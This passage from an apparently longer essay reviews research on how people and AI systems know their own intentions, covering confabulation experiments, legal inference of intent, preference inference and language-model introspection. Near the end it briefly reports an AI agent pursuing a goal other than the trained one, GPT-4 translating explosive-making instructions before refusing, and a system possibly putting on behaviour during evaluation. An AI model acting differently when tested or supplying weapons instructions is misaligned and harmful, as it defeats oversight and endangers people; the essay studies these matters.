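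The detection account is also compatible with a few mistakes. Nichols and Stich allow that people can form beliefs about their own states by using their theory of mind as well as through the monitoring mechanism, and they leave open which prevails when the two conflict. Their account would be very hard to test if the theory always prevailed, so they would have to expect the mechanism to prevail at least when the intention is clear and the person is asked about it at the time.

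Timing matters because the mechanism copies a state only when something activates it. If the woman never thought about her intention at the meeting, and nobody asks her why she raised her hand until the following week, she may have no earlier belief about her intention to remember. She would then have to reconstruct the intention from the minutes and from what she knows about herself, even if she could have detected it when she raised her hand.

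Mistakes about reasons are also weak evidence against detection, because Nichols and Stich expect people to make them. It would be much more damaging if tampering with the evidence of what people did led them, moments after acting, to sincerely claim an intention they never had.

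## Experiments on how people learn what they intended

Psychologists have found that people make sincere mistakes about their reasons, their preferences and when they made their decisions. These mistakes are evidence against self-knowledge of intention only if people are also wrong about what they were trying to do, and in the best-known experiments they mostly aren't.

### Four identical pairs of stockings

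Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe a supposed consumer survey in which 52 passers-by looked at four pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewer asked whether it might have affected their choice, virtually everyone denied it, and many looked worried, as if they had misheard or were talking to a lunatic. A survey of 378 people with four different nightgowns also showed a bias to the right.

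Psychologists call such answers confabulation, which means giving a false explanation of one's own conduct without realizing that it is made up. Nisbett and Wilson think people produce these explanations by asking themselves what would plausibly cause someone to act that way. A man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people has probably relied on a general idea of why people enjoy parties. He uses his private knowledge only to rule out obvious exceptions, such as the presence of people he strongly dislikes.

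A woman who chose the stockings on the right was wrong about what had influenced her, but she still intended to pick the best pair, and to pick that pair, and nothing in the survey suggests she was wrong about either intention. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) similarly objects that sceptics treat the causes of a decision as what people introspect, when they should be asking about the process of deciding. That seems right about the stockings. The woman may have chosen them because she thought they looked sheerer, without knowing that their position had made them look that way. However, this defence covers only the thoughts she had while choosing, and her account of those thoughts won't help anyone predict whether she would choose the same pair tomorrow if it were at the other end of the table.

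Nisbett and Wilson admit that some people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. They also say they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong. They add, however, that their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than their subjects' reports.

### Readers and onlookers

If people explain their judgments with common-sense theories, outsiders who hold the same theories should explain them just as well. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by giving women a long file on an applicant for a counselling job at a crisis centre. They varied five facts, including whether the applicant was good-looking, had excellent academic results and had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The women judged how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible the applicant was, then said how each fact had affected each judgment. Other people,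 who never saw the file, estimated how such facts would affect their own judgments.

The readers' reports and the outsiders' estimates were very similar, with correlations between .77 and .99. Both groups were accurate about judgments of intelligence, where the readers' reports correlated .94 with the real effects of the five facts and the outsiders' estimates correlated .98. The readers' reports showed little or no accuracy for the other three judgments (−.31 for liking, .14 for sympathy and .11 for flexibility), and the outsiders did no better. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that even a correct report is no evidence of introspection unless it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

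That is a good standard, but the experiment is weaker evidence than the correlations suggest. Each correlation compares averages for only five facts. Averages also hide what individual readers knew about themselves, such as a reader who knew she was unusually fond of clumsy people. Critics who reanalysed the data found clear evidence that the readers had some access to what had influenced them.

More importantly for intentions, Nisbett and Wilson allow that people know more than observers do about their own emotions, evaluations and plans, and that someone may know whether he was pursuing a particular intention when an onlooker would get it wrong. Their evidence therefore supports a point that Nichols and Stich had already built into the detection view, that people may know what they want and still have to work out which wish they acted on. It does not support the idea that people have to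 see what they do before they know what they are aiming at.

Two older experiments that Nisbett and Wilson review come closer to the retrospective view. Bem and McConnell had students write essays against their own opinions. Those who felt they had freely chosen to do so moved towards the view they had defended. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, these students gave their new opinion as their old one, while students in a control group remembered accurately. The experiment tested memory for opinions rather than intentions, but if people also revise their memories of what they intended, an author who says "This is the book I was trying to write all along" gives us very little evidence about what she was trying to do three years ago.

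In the other experiment, Valins and Ray let people with a fear of snakes hear what they believed was their own heartbeat, which stayed calm whenever a picture of a snake appeared. These people then went closer to a live boa constrictor than people who had heard the same sounds but knew they weren't heartbeats. But when they were asked directly how frightened they were of snakes, their answers showed no change. This is hard to explain on any simple version of the self-interpretation view, since the misleading evidence affected what people did but not what they said about themselves.

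### Explaining someone else's choice as one's own

The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga and his colleagues studied patients whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain to treat severe epilepsy. In most of these patients, only the left half can speak. It receives what appears to the right of the point where the patient is looking. The right half receives what appears to the left, and it controls the left hand.

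In the best-known trial, the researchers showed a chicken's claw to the left half of a patient's brain and a snowy scene to the right half. They asked him to point to related pictures. His right hand chose a chicken and his left hand chose a shovel. Asked why, he answered without hesitation that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The left half of his brain, which produced this answer, had no information about the snow.

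Gazzaniga also describes briefly showing the silent half of a patient's brain an instruction to walk. The patient got up and began to leave. When Gazzaniga asked where he was going, he said he was going to get a Coke. This is closer to an invented intention than anything in the stocking survey, because the aim he gave played no part in making him get up.

Defenders of detection can answer that no internal monitor could pass on information that never reached it. That explains why the man didn't know why he had stood up, but not why he gave a reason instead of saying he didn't know. The case is also awkward for Anscombe, because the man answered the question "Why?" at once, without observing himself, and sounded like someone with practical knowledge. She could reply that he didn't have such knowledge, because his thought about the Coke wasn't guiding his movements when he stood up. That reply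 is fair, but it implies that an agent can't tell from how easily she answers whether she has practical knowledge or is confabulating.

An invented intention can become real when the person acts on it, but only from then on. Suppose the man then walks to the machine and buys a Coke. His explanation is now true of the rest of the walk, because he acted on it, but it is still false of the moment when he stood up.

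Few people have had this operation, so we can't learn from the trials how often other people confabulate. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) studied the question in ordinary volunteers. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. After each choice, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and sometimes asked for a reason, but on a few trials he used sleight of hand to give them the rejected photograph instead.

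People noticed no more than about a quarter of the switches. When they missed one, they explained a choice they hadn't made, and some named features that only the rejected face had. For example, a man who had pointed to a dark-haired woman might say he preferred blondes. The researchers called this choice blindness. It also occurred among supermarket shoppers who tasted jam or tea, and Ghorbanpour and Klincewicz have since produced it in an adventure video game, where women detected the switches more often than men.

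Choice blindness is the strongest evidence for the self-interpretation view, because the false evidence people were holding shaped what they said about themselves within seconds. It is weaker evidence against the detection view than it first appears. A man who points to a face presumably knows which one he is pointing to, but by the time he has to explain his choice, he has finished pointing and no longer needs to remember which face it was. Nichols and Stich's mechanism could have worked perfectly when he pointed and left no lasting record.

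The experiment gives Hegel's followers mixed support. As they would expect, another person who saw the switch could correct the man's account of himself. But the man is wrong about his deed as well as his intention, because he thinks he pointed to the blonde. People who learn their intentions from their deeds need to remember those deeds correctly.

The choice between faces also mattered little to the participants. People who accept that they chose a photograph they had not chosen might not so easily accept a false account of a more important decision, such as a marriage proposal. Choice blindness is therefore better evidence about passing preferences than about aims that people pursue for hours or years.

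### The moment of deciding

In the 1980s the physiologist Benjamin Libet asked people to move a hand whenever they felt like it while watching a spot circle a clock face. Afterwards they said where the spot had been when they first felt the urge to move. On average they placed the urge about 200 milliseconds before their muscles became active, but the brain activity that normally precedes such movements had begun at least 300 milliseconds before that. Many people have taken this as evidence against free will. The question for self-knowledge is how the participants arrived at the time they reported.

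Banks and Isham (2009), in *We Infer Rather Than Perceive the Moment We Decided to Act*, tried to mislead participants about when they had acted. Participants heard a beep 5 to 60 milliseconds after they acted, which made the act seem to come later than it did. They reported deciding later when the beep came later, and at every delay except the shortest, they reported deciding after their muscles had begun to move. In another experiment, participants watched their own hand on video. When the picture lagged by 120 milliseconds, they reported deciding 44 milliseconds later than when there was no lag.

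Nobody decides to press a button after starting to press it, so these reports can't come simply from observing an inner event. Banks and Isham conclude that people largely infer when they decided from when they seem to have acted. A 120-millisecond lag in the video moved people's reports by little more than a third of that, which suggests that they rely on more than what they see. They might also use the feeling of the moving hand or some awareness of the decision itself.

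In *Manipulating the experienced onset of intention after action execution*, Lau and colleagues (2007) delivered a magnetic pulse over the presupplementary motor area, a brain region that helps prepare voluntary movements. The pulse came either immediately after a participant acted or 200 milliseconds later. In both cases, participants judged that their intention came earlier and their movement later than they otherwise would have. Three control studies suggested that the effect depended on stimulating that region within a limited time. Lau and colleagues propose that the brain judges when something happened by combining several noisy cues, some of which arrive after the act.

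A demonstration by Wu (2019), in *The Feeling of Volition as a Retrospective Observational Inference*, suggests how such an error feels. Participants flexed a thumb whenever they chose. As soon as a sensor detected the movement, a magnetic pulse made the thumb twitch. Many said the twitch had come before their own decision, although the machine could respond only once they had started to move. Some felt the machine had read their mind and beaten them to it.

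*Free Will and Neuroscience*, a review of this research, concludes that people partly reconstruct their intentions from what happens after they act. But the experiments support this only for the time of an intention. Participants could misjudge when they intended to move and still know that they intended to. None of them thought she had been trying to do anything other than move her hand. Each had also agreed to move it before the session began, so she had a plan that she did not learn about from the beep.

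The method has problems of its own. *Timing and awareness of movement decisions* notes that even the speed of the clock changes the times people report. People may also think they are being asked about their final decision, in which case the stages before it could have been conscious too. *On Measuring the Perceived Onsets of Spontaneous Actions* (Lau, Rogers and Passingham, 2006) reports that activity in the presupplementary motor area increases when people have to time their intentions, so the task may alter what it is supposed to measure.

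There is also evidence that the moment when people feel an intention begin corresponds to a real event in the brain. *Neuronal responses in the human primary motor cortex* (2025) reports 12 sessions with a paralysed man who has 96 electrodes in the part of his brain that controls the hand. A computer detects when he means to close his hand, and electrical stimulation of his muscles closes it. The researchers could also make his hand close when he hadn't intended it. Activity in his motor cortex coincided with the moment he felt his intention begin. The study had only one participant, who was an expert user of the device. Still, there would be no reason to expect this match if later events entirely determined when he felt the intention begin.

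### A choice to add or subtract

In *Reading Hidden Intentions in the Human Brain*, Haynes, Sakai and colleagues (2007) tested whether the *content* of an intention is already there before the act, using eight participants in a brain scanner. At the word "select", each participant silently chose whether to add or subtract. After a delay of between 2.7 and 10.8 seconds, two numbers appeared. Two seconds later, the participant saw four possible answers, including the correct sum and the correct difference, and pressed a button for the one they had reached. The researchers could tell from this answer which task the participant had chosen.

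The researchers trained a computer program on some of the scans and tested it on others. The program identified the participant's choice 71% of the time from activity in the medial prefrontal cortex during the delay, compared with 50% for guessing. It couldn't have been detecting preparation for a particular finger movement, because the answers appeared in random positions and participants didn't yet know which button to press. The two choices differed in the detailed pattern of activity but not in its overall level.

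The result is evidence against the constitutive thesis. During the delay, participants had done nothing to show which task they had chosen, and nobody else had an opinion about it, yet their brains were already in different states depending on what they were going to do. A defender of the thesis can point out that the researchers needed the button presses to learn which pattern went with which choice, but they needed them only to label the patterns. If participants had waited for the numbers before choosing, the researchers would have found no such difference during the delay.

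An accuracy of 71% in eight people is modest, and adding and subtracting are unusually clear-cut tasks. The result is compatible with the view that actions settle what a person intended only when the intention was vague or conflicted.

Haynes and colleagues did not ask participants to report their choices during the delay, so they did not test self-knowledge directly. But participants gave one of the two wrong answers only about 5% of the time, which suggests that they were holding on to a choice and carrying it out. They almost certainly could have said which it was. Because participants varied their choices at random, an observer with no scanner would have had to guess. By Nisbett and Wilson's standard, people probably do have real awareness of simple intentions, because they can beat the outsider's guess. The experiment doesn't show whether participants detected the choice, knew it by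 making it, or, as Carruthers would say, interpreted the word "add" said silently to themselves.

In *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, Webb and Sheeran (2006) pooled 47 experiments on longer-term intentions. Researchers randomly assigned people to a control group or to a treatment that strengthened an intention, then compared what the two groups did. The treatments raised intentions by *d* = 0.66, a medium-to-large effect, and changed behaviour by *d* = 0.36, a small-to-medium effect, where *d* is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores.

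Researchers in this field normally measure intentions by asking people what they intend. If people didn't know their intentions until they acted, it would be surprising for changes in what they say beforehand to accompany changes in what they later do. The treatments may also have affected behaviour in other ways, such as by teaching people how to do something, so the link between stated intention and action could be weaker than it looks.

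The review *The Intention-Behavior Gap* cites the same result as a warning that changing people's intentions doesn't guarantee a change in what they do. Suppose a talk persuades a group of smokers to say they will quit, and half are still smoking a month later. Some of that half may have meant it and failed, and others may never have been as set on quitting as they thought. We can't work out from the averages how many smokers belong in each group.

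### Better ways of asking

*Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980) argues that the reliability of a report depends on what people are asked to report. People can usually report what they are attending to if they speak while they work, or just after a short task, while they still remember it. They do much worse when asked to explain why they did something or describe an influence they never noticed. For example, a woman doing long multiplication can say "carry the two" as she carries it, but if someone asks her a week later why she set out the sum as she did, she will probably make up a plausible answer.

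On this view, the stocking survey asked people for something they had never had in mind. "What are you trying to do?" is usually a much easier question, because people tend to keep an unfamiliar task in mind while they are doing it, though a driver on autopilot may not. Delay also matters, since reports that people give only after finishing a task have contained a good deal of forgetting and invention. Thinking harder about one's reasons does not always help either. In an experiment by Wilson and colleagues, when people wrote down why they liked or disliked some puzzles before rating them, their ratings were worse at predicting how long they went on to play with each one. People's stated attitudes tend to match their behaviour more closely when they attend to their feelings instead.

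Nisbett and Wilson had acknowledged that their studies couldn't show that people were *never* accurate about their own mental processes. They said that showing this would require interrupting people in the middle of a process or coaching them in introspection. Petitmengin and colleagues tried coaching in *A Gap in Nisbett and Wilson's Findings?* (2013). They repeated the experiment with switched photographs, but had an expert interviewer help participants describe how they had made some of their choices. With this help, participants detected the switch in 80% of cases.

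This large improvement suggests that many failures in the original experiment came from poor attention or memory rather than a complete lack of access to how people decided. But it doesn't show that the interviews gave people that access. Someone who has spent several minutes recalling a face will be quicker to notice when she is holding a photo of a different one, whether or not she has learned anything about her reasons. Petitmengin and colleagues also accept that, without such help, people are usually unaware of how they decide.

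When researchers described a switched-photograph experiment to participants who had just been through one, 84% said they would have noticed the switch. The psychologist Emily Pronin coined the term "introspection illusion" for a wider pattern in which people trust introspection as a guide to themselves, give little weight to their own behavior, and treat other people's introspections as unreliable. Because of this illusion, a speaker's confidence is poor evidence that her account of her reasons is right. The illusion doesn't mean that introspection usually fails, and the experiments are too few and too artificial to show how often it does in ordinary life. Wilson himself conceded in 2002 that the 1977 claims had gone too far.

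The table compares the main results with the four positions: that the action settles what the agent intended, that agents know their intention in acting, that they detect it, and that they learn it by interpreting themselves.

| Study | What people misreported | Which positions it helps or hurts |
|---|---|---|
| Nisbett and Wilson, stockings | What influenced their preference | Helps self-interpretation about reasons; detection allows for such errors |
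| Nisbett and Bellows, job applicant | What influenced three of four judgments | Helps self-interpretation, though the data are thin |
| Gazzaniga, split-brain patients | Why they pointed or stood up | Helps self-interpretation; hurts knowledge in acting somewhat, but only in rare patients |
| Johansson, Hall and colleagues, switched photographs | Which face they had chosen, and why | Helps self-interpretation; hurts detection only if it should leave a lasting record |
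| Petitmengin and colleagues, guided interviews | The same, but much less often | Weakens the case for self-interpretation; compatible with detection or better memory |
| Banks and Isham, delayed feedback | When they decided | Hurts detection of the moment of deciding; neutral about what people intended |
| Lau and colleagues, stimulation after the act | When they intended and when they moved | Hurts detection of the moment of intending; neutral about what people intended |
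| Haynes and colleagues, adding or subtracting | Nothing | Hurts the view that the deed settles the intention; fits the other three |
| Webb and Sheeran, changed intentions | Unclear, since many may simply not have followed through | Hurts the claim that people learn their aims only by acting; doesn't separate the other three |

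## Whether conduct alone reveals an intention

People can be sincerely wrong about their reasons, so an observer might learn more by ignoring what they say and watching what they do. This approach appeals especially to people who study organizations, because a hospital or a railway has no inner speech to report and its official statement of aims may be outdated.

### The purpose of a system

The British management consultant Stafford Beer held that the purpose of a system is what it does. He worked in cybernetics, the study of how machines, organisms and organizations regulate themselves. In *What is cybernetics?* (2002), he recommended this maxim as a better starting point than the usual talk of good intentions. Dash (2024), in *Systems*, goes further and advises people to begin by assuming that a system's results are exactly what it was designed to produce.

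One of Beer's own examples shows a difficulty with inferring a system's purpose from its results. A car company moved spare parts between repair shops so slowly that his car broke down in new ways while he waited. He guessed that the company saw this system as a way to tie up less money in parts, but to him it was a system for not supplying them. Beer accepted that purposes are something observers attribute to a system, and two observers of the same delays could attribute different ones.

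In 2025 Scott Alexander argued against the maxim on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. If it were true, he wrote, the purpose of a cancer hospital would be to cure two-thirds of its patients, and the purpose of New York's buses would be to emit carbon dioxide. In fact the hospital's staff try to cure as many patients as they can, and they fail with a third because cancer is hard to cure. The buses emit carbon dioxide as a side effect of moving people around.

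Alexander added a better argument in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID*, whose title abbreviates the maxim. Suppose the hospital's cure rate is about to rise from 66% to 70%. If its purpose were to cure 66%, the managers should welcome a proposal to keep the rate there by getting one of their doctors drinking again. They would obviously fire whoever suggested it, and they would probably adopt a cheap and easy treatment that cured more people. Alexander is still judging the hospital by conduct, specifically by what its managers *would* do in situations that haven't come up.

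Reddy, in *Come On Scott Alexander, Obviously The Purpose Of A System Is Sometimes What It Does*, concedes that the maxim is a poor guide to hospitals and armies, which face hard problems. He thinks it works when an organization's own incentives explain its results. For example, a civil service may say it wants rapid innovation but promote people who avoid risks. Reddy distinguishes the goals in individuals' minds from the purposes of systems. A thermostat's purpose is to keep a room warm, and the purpose of a bird's wings is flight, although nobody designed them.

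This is a reasonable use of the word "purpose", but it makes the maxim irrelevant to intentions, since a wing doesn't intend anything. The senior civil servants may sincerely want innovation without seeing what their promotion decisions reward.

Another defender pointed out that Beer's clients used to excuse failing arrangements by repeating what they were meant to achieve. He argued that anyone who keeps an arrangement going while knowing its results has accepted those results as its real purpose. He cited a joke about a man who gets a new cat from the shelter each time coyotes eat his outdoor cat, until a neighbour tells him that he is just feeding shelter cats to coyotes.

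After the third cat's death, the man can't claim he had no idea what would happen. But he wants a cat, and he would be delighted if the coyotes moved away. His record shows that he tolerates the deaths, which may be bad enough, but not that he intends them.

The commenter Leah Libresco Sargeant suggested asking whether a system would gladly switch to producing the good result without the bad one. The man with the cats would, and so would the hospital. Alexander found this interesting but thought the question might have no answer for an organization. A charity's donors and board might happily stop paying its chief executive a high salary, but the chief executive would not want them to. An individual can have conflicting wishes too, but there is usually a fact about what she would do.

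### How courts infer intention

Many crimes require intention, and defendants have a motive to deny it. English and American judges used to presume that people intend the natural consequences of their acts. This presumption resembles Hegel's right of the objectivity of action.

The 1960 English case *DPP v Smith* shows how inferring intention from conduct can go wrong. Smith was driving a car with stolen goods in it. When a constable told him to stop, he accelerated with the constable clinging to the side. The constable fell into the path of another car and died. The House of Lords, then the highest court, restored Smith's conviction for murder. It held that if an ordinary person would have seen serious injury as the likely result, it made no difference what Smith himself had foreseen. Jurors who follow that rule are deciding what an ordinary person would have expected, rather than inferring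 Smith's intention from the way he drove.

In section 8 of the Criminal Justice Act 1967, Parliament rejected the rule that a jury must conclude that a defendant intended or foresaw a result just because it was a natural and probable consequence of what he did. The jury must consider all the evidence and draw whatever inferences seem proper. It can still infer that a man who fired a loaded gun at someone's chest meant to hurt him, but it must believe that this particular man had that intention.

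The United States Supreme Court took a similar view in *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979). David Sandstrom admitted killing a woman but denied doing so purposely or knowingly. The trial judge told the jury that the law presumes people intend the ordinary consequences of their voluntary acts. The Supreme Court held unanimously that jurors could have taken this to mean that they had to find intention, or that Sandstrom had to disprove it. Either requirement would have been unconstitutional, because the prosecution has to prove every element of a crime beyond reasonable doubt.

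English judges also had to decide how to treat results that a defendant foresees but doesn't want. In *R v Woollin* (1998), a man had lost his temper and thrown his three-month-old son onto a hard surface, killing him. The prosecution did not claim that he wanted to kill or seriously injure the baby. The House of Lords said that in such a case a jury may find intention only if death or serious injury was a virtual certainty, barring some unforeseen intervention, and the defendant realized this. The trial judge had used the weaker test of a "substantial risk", so the Lords reduced the conviction from murder to manslaughter.

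A jury applying the virtual-certainty test still has to decide what the defendant realized, which it infers from what he did, knew and said. The test also lets a jury find that someone intended a result he wasn't aiming at, such as the poisoning by Anscombe's man at the pump. In 2003 the Court of Appeal described foresight of a virtually certain result as evidence of intention rather than intention itself, though it saw very little difference between the two in practice.

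That may be a sensible way to decide who counts as a murderer. It is less useful for learning what someone is trying to achieve, since a jury could find intention both in a man who wants the household dead and in one who is only doing his job.

### One choice, opposite goals

Jurors normally assume that a defendant was reasonably good at getting what he wanted. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how much depends on this assumption. They imagine an observer who already knows what an agent would do in every situation and wants to work out the agent's goals and its "planner", the process that turns those goals into choices, including any biases and mistakes.

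Suppose a carer can either give a sick man medicine that will cure him or leave it in the cupboard. Ruth wants him to recover, and she is perfectly competent, so she always chooses the option that serves her goals best. Vera wants him to die, but she is perfectly incompetent, so she always chooses the option that serves her goals worst. Both therefore give him the medicine, and this act alone doesn't reveal which of them wants him to recover.

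| Carer | Give the medicine | Leave it in the cupboard | How she chooses | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | +1 | −1 | Takes the higher number | Gives the medicine |
| Vera | −1 | +1 | Takes the lower number | Gives the medicine |

Armstrong and Mindermann write a planner as a function *p* that turns goals *R* into conduct, *p*(*R*). They define the reversed planner −*p* to do with any goals what *p* would do with the opposite goals. Vera has the reversed planner and the opposite goals, so her conduct is −*p*(−*R*) = *p*(*R*), the same as Ruth's.

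Watching the two women for longer wouldn't reveal their intentions, because the reversals cancel out in every choice they face. Questioning them wouldn't help either, since they also choose what to say, and Vera would choose her words as badly as her other actions. A carer with no goals at all might also give the medicine every evening, simply because that is what she does. In fact, any goals would produce the conduct we observed if paired with the right planner.

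Preferring the simplest explanation gives little reason to choose Ruth over Vera, although Vera seems absurdly complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that would produce a description of the agent. They prove that, given a reasonable programming language, Vera is about as simple as Ruth, because a program for Vera needs only to take the program for Ruth and reverse two things. They also conjecture, with informal arguments, that a carer without goals is simpler than any realistic person, because a realistic description has to include the person's biases in detail. For example, people will offer more or less for goods depending on the last digits of their social security number, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

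They conclude that observers need "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Observation alone can't supply these assumptions. People often agree about one another's aims because they share many of them.

Someone like Vera could hardly exist. To choose the worst option every time, she would have to work out which option was best, and that would take as much skill as Ruth has. Jurors can therefore rule her out, but they do so from a general understanding of how minds work, not from watching the defendant.

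The same problem arises in a milder form with ordinary people. Alexander describes a student who writes every term paper the night before it is due and may fail his course. Some self-help writers would say that he secretly wants to fail, perhaps to defy a strict father. Alexander thinks the student probably just gives too much weight to the comfort of the next few hours, as most people do. The late nights fit both explanations, so they don't show on their own whether he wants to fail or wants to pass and is going about it badly.

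### If the result were going to happen anyway

The student's friends could learn more if his situation changed. Suppose his father finds out that the student plans to become a musician whatever his grades, and is as disappointed as he could be. If the student was failing to disappoint his father, he no longer has any reason to fail, and his papers should improve. If he still writes them at the last minute, he probably wasn't doing it to disappoint his father.

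*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) builds a definition of intention on this idea. An agent intends to cause an outcome by an action if some other action would have been just as good for the agent had it also been guaranteed to cause that outcome. Roughly, people intend a result if they wouldn't have acted had it been certain to happen anyway.

In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. He intends to collect the money, because he would leave the garage alone if the insurer were going to pay him anyway. He doesn't intend to destroy the car, because he would still start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. This definition matches what lawyers call direct intent. Indirect intent covers side effects that a person foresees as almost certain. If Bob knew that Alice was asleep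 in the car, he still wouldn't intend her death on this definition, but an English jury could find that he did.

The definition also gives the right result for the woman who turns on a light and alerts a burglar. She would still turn on the light if the burglar were going to be alerted anyway, but not if the room were about to light up by itself, so she intends to light the room and doesn't intend to alert the burglar. Ward and colleagues also prove that, on their definition, agents can intend only what they believe they can affect. The woman has no idea that the burglar is there, so this result alone rules out an intention to alert him.

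Her further aim may have been to read, to make the house look occupied, or both. Suppose each of these is worth 3 to her and getting up is worth −1, so that turning on the light is worth 3 + 3 − 1 = 5. If she could read anyway, staying in her chair would be worth only 3, so she would still get up. The same is true if the house would look occupied anyway. An observer who checked one aim at a time would therefore wrongly conclude that she had neither. But if both results were guaranteed, staying in her chair would be worth 6, and she wouldn't get up. Ward and colleagues look for the smallest *set* of outcomes that, if guaranteed, would make another action just as good. On their definition, she intends everything in that set.

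This definition depends on what the agent believes and values, which an observer can't see. Ward and colleagues therefore offer a behavioural version, in which someone guarantees the outcome and watches whether the agent acts differently. They apply it to a program that other researchers had trained to play CoinRun, a video game where the player crosses a level to collect a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers put the coin directly in front of the program, it ignored the coin and carried on to the right. A program trained with coins in many different places took the nearby coin and no longer headed for the end of the level.

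In the original game, an observer could easily have concluded that both programs wanted the coin. Their trainers couldn't settle the question by saying what they had trained the programs to do, because a trained agent may not adopt the goal its training rewarded (Ward, 2025, *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*). Moving the coin settled it, which any number of ordinary games would not have done.

However, it is hard to guarantee one outcome without changing anything else. If a burglar alarm went off by itself, it would guarantee that the burglar was alerted, but the woman would then probably stay in the dark and phone the police. Seeing that she left the light off, a careless observer would conclude that she had originally turned it on to alert him.

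Ward and colleagues report a real case of this kind with GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023. A user asked it to translate French instructions for making an explosive, and it did. When the user added that they already knew how to make the explosive, it refused. Applied naively, the behavioural test implies that GPT-4 had translated the instructions *in order to* teach the user how to make it. More likely, the extra sentence drew attention to what the instructions were for.

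The test doesn't solve the problem of Ruth and Vera either. If the sick man were certain to recover anyway, Ruth would save herself the trouble of fetching the medicine. Vera would also leave it in the cupboard, because her preferences about trouble are the opposite of Ruth's too, and she always acts against her preferences. An observer would conclude that both had been trying to cure him. Ward and colleagues prove that the behavioural test agrees with their original definition if an agent makes the best choice by its own goals in every situation and changes course only when it gains by doing so. Vera isn't such an agent, so the proof doesn't cover her. Real people don't fully meet these conditions either. For example, a man who locks his door every night out of habit may keep locking it after he moves into a building with a guard.

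Whether a perfect set of tests would leave anything out depends on what an intention is. Ward mentions theories on which having an intention is being disposed to act in certain ways. On these theories, it makes little sense to say that Vera secretly wants the man dead, because she has exactly the same dispositions as Ruth. Other theories explain mental states by what an agent represents internally, so they can say that the two women differ because Ruth's goal is the man's recovery and Vera's is his death. The internal view seems better here, since Vera's story makes sense, but it implies that a complete record of what someone did and would do might not be enough to reveal their intention.

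### What only the agent may know

If a person is ordinarily competent, a record of what they did is usually enough to establish their immediate aim. A woman who crosses a dark room and flips a switch almost certainly meant to turn on the light. The record can also refute what someone says about a more distant aim. If a man wore a mask into a bank and had a car waiting outside, his claim that he went only to ask about a loan is hard to believe.

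When several aims would have led to the same act, someone has to vary the situation to find out which one the agent had. This is fairly easy when the agent faces the same choice repeatedly. A hospital considers new treatments every year, and the student will soon have another paper to write. But the woman turned on the light only once. If her friends try the experiment a week later, with a car in the drive so that the house looks occupied, she may no longer be nervous. If they instead ask what she would have done that evening had the car been there, her answer would be another self-report, and she might be guessing.

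Intentions are even harder to infer from conduct when agents know that someone is testing them. Suppose a swindler brings an old man soup to get into his will, and a suspicious niece tells him that the will is already signed. If he guesses that she is testing him, he will keep bringing soup for a few more months to hide his motive.

In *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, Chiappetta and Mahari (2026) propose a way to measure how far AI systems behave like agents with intentions. They would score a system from 0 to 4 on purpose, foresight, volition, commitment over time and coherence, and average the results. They describe the method as unvalidated and warn of a similar risk, that a system could put on such behaviour during the evaluation. Even an accurate score would show only how purposeful the conduct was, not what it was for, so the swindler and a devoted neighbour would both score very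 well.

An intention sometimes produces no conduct to interpret. A woman might decide on Thursday to resign and change her mind on Sunday, without telling anyone or acting on the decision. Her manager could study her emails from that weekend and find no sign of the plan. He could learn of it only from her, and only while she still remembered it.

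## Whether language models have access to their own states

Researchers can check a language model's statements about itself much more thoroughly than a manager can check an employee's account of a plan she dropped. They can record the activity inside the model, alter it, and run the same conversation again.

A language model is a program that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text so far. It processes text in a series of layers, each of which represents every token as a long list of numbers called activations. Developers train models on large amounts of human writing, in which people often describe their own thoughts. A model can therefore produce a convincing account of its inner workings even if that account is entirely false.

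### Two definitions of introspection

In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked Google's Gemini to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. The description included reading the poem aloud several times, which Gemini had no means of doing. They think Gemini was imitating how human writers talk about their work.

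On one proposed definition, a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process connects that state to the report. A report is grounded if the state it describes helps to cause it. Under this definition, accuracy alone isn't enough. Lindsey (2026) points out in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* that a model may correctly call itself "a transformer-based language model" only because its developers trained it to.

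Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, think this definition is too easy to satisfy. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes up. The man correctly reports that he has a fever, and the fever caused his report by way of the thermometer. But he learned this by reading the thermometer, which the experimenter could do equally well.

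They therefore say that a model introspects only if it gets information about its internal states by a process that, even if imperfect, is more reliable than any that a third party with no special knowledge of the situation could use with the same amount of computation or less.

The two definitions reflect different views of how people know themselves. Comșa and Shanahan note that their definition fits accounts on which people understand themselves by applying their theory of mind to their own behaviour. They begin their paper with a line from E. M. Forster, "How do I know what I think until I see what I say?" Song and colleagues prefer a definition closer to the traditional idea of privileged access.

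### Guessing the temperature

Whether a model can introspect its temperature, a setting that controls how random its output is, depends on which of the definitions is used. The model gives every possible next token a score, divides the scores by the temperature, and turns the results into probabilities. If one token scores 2 and the only other token scores 0, the model picks the higher-scoring token 98% of the time at a temperature of 0.5 and 73% of the time at a temperature of 2. Whoever runs the model chooses the temperature, so the model can't have learned it in training, and it has no direct way to look it up.

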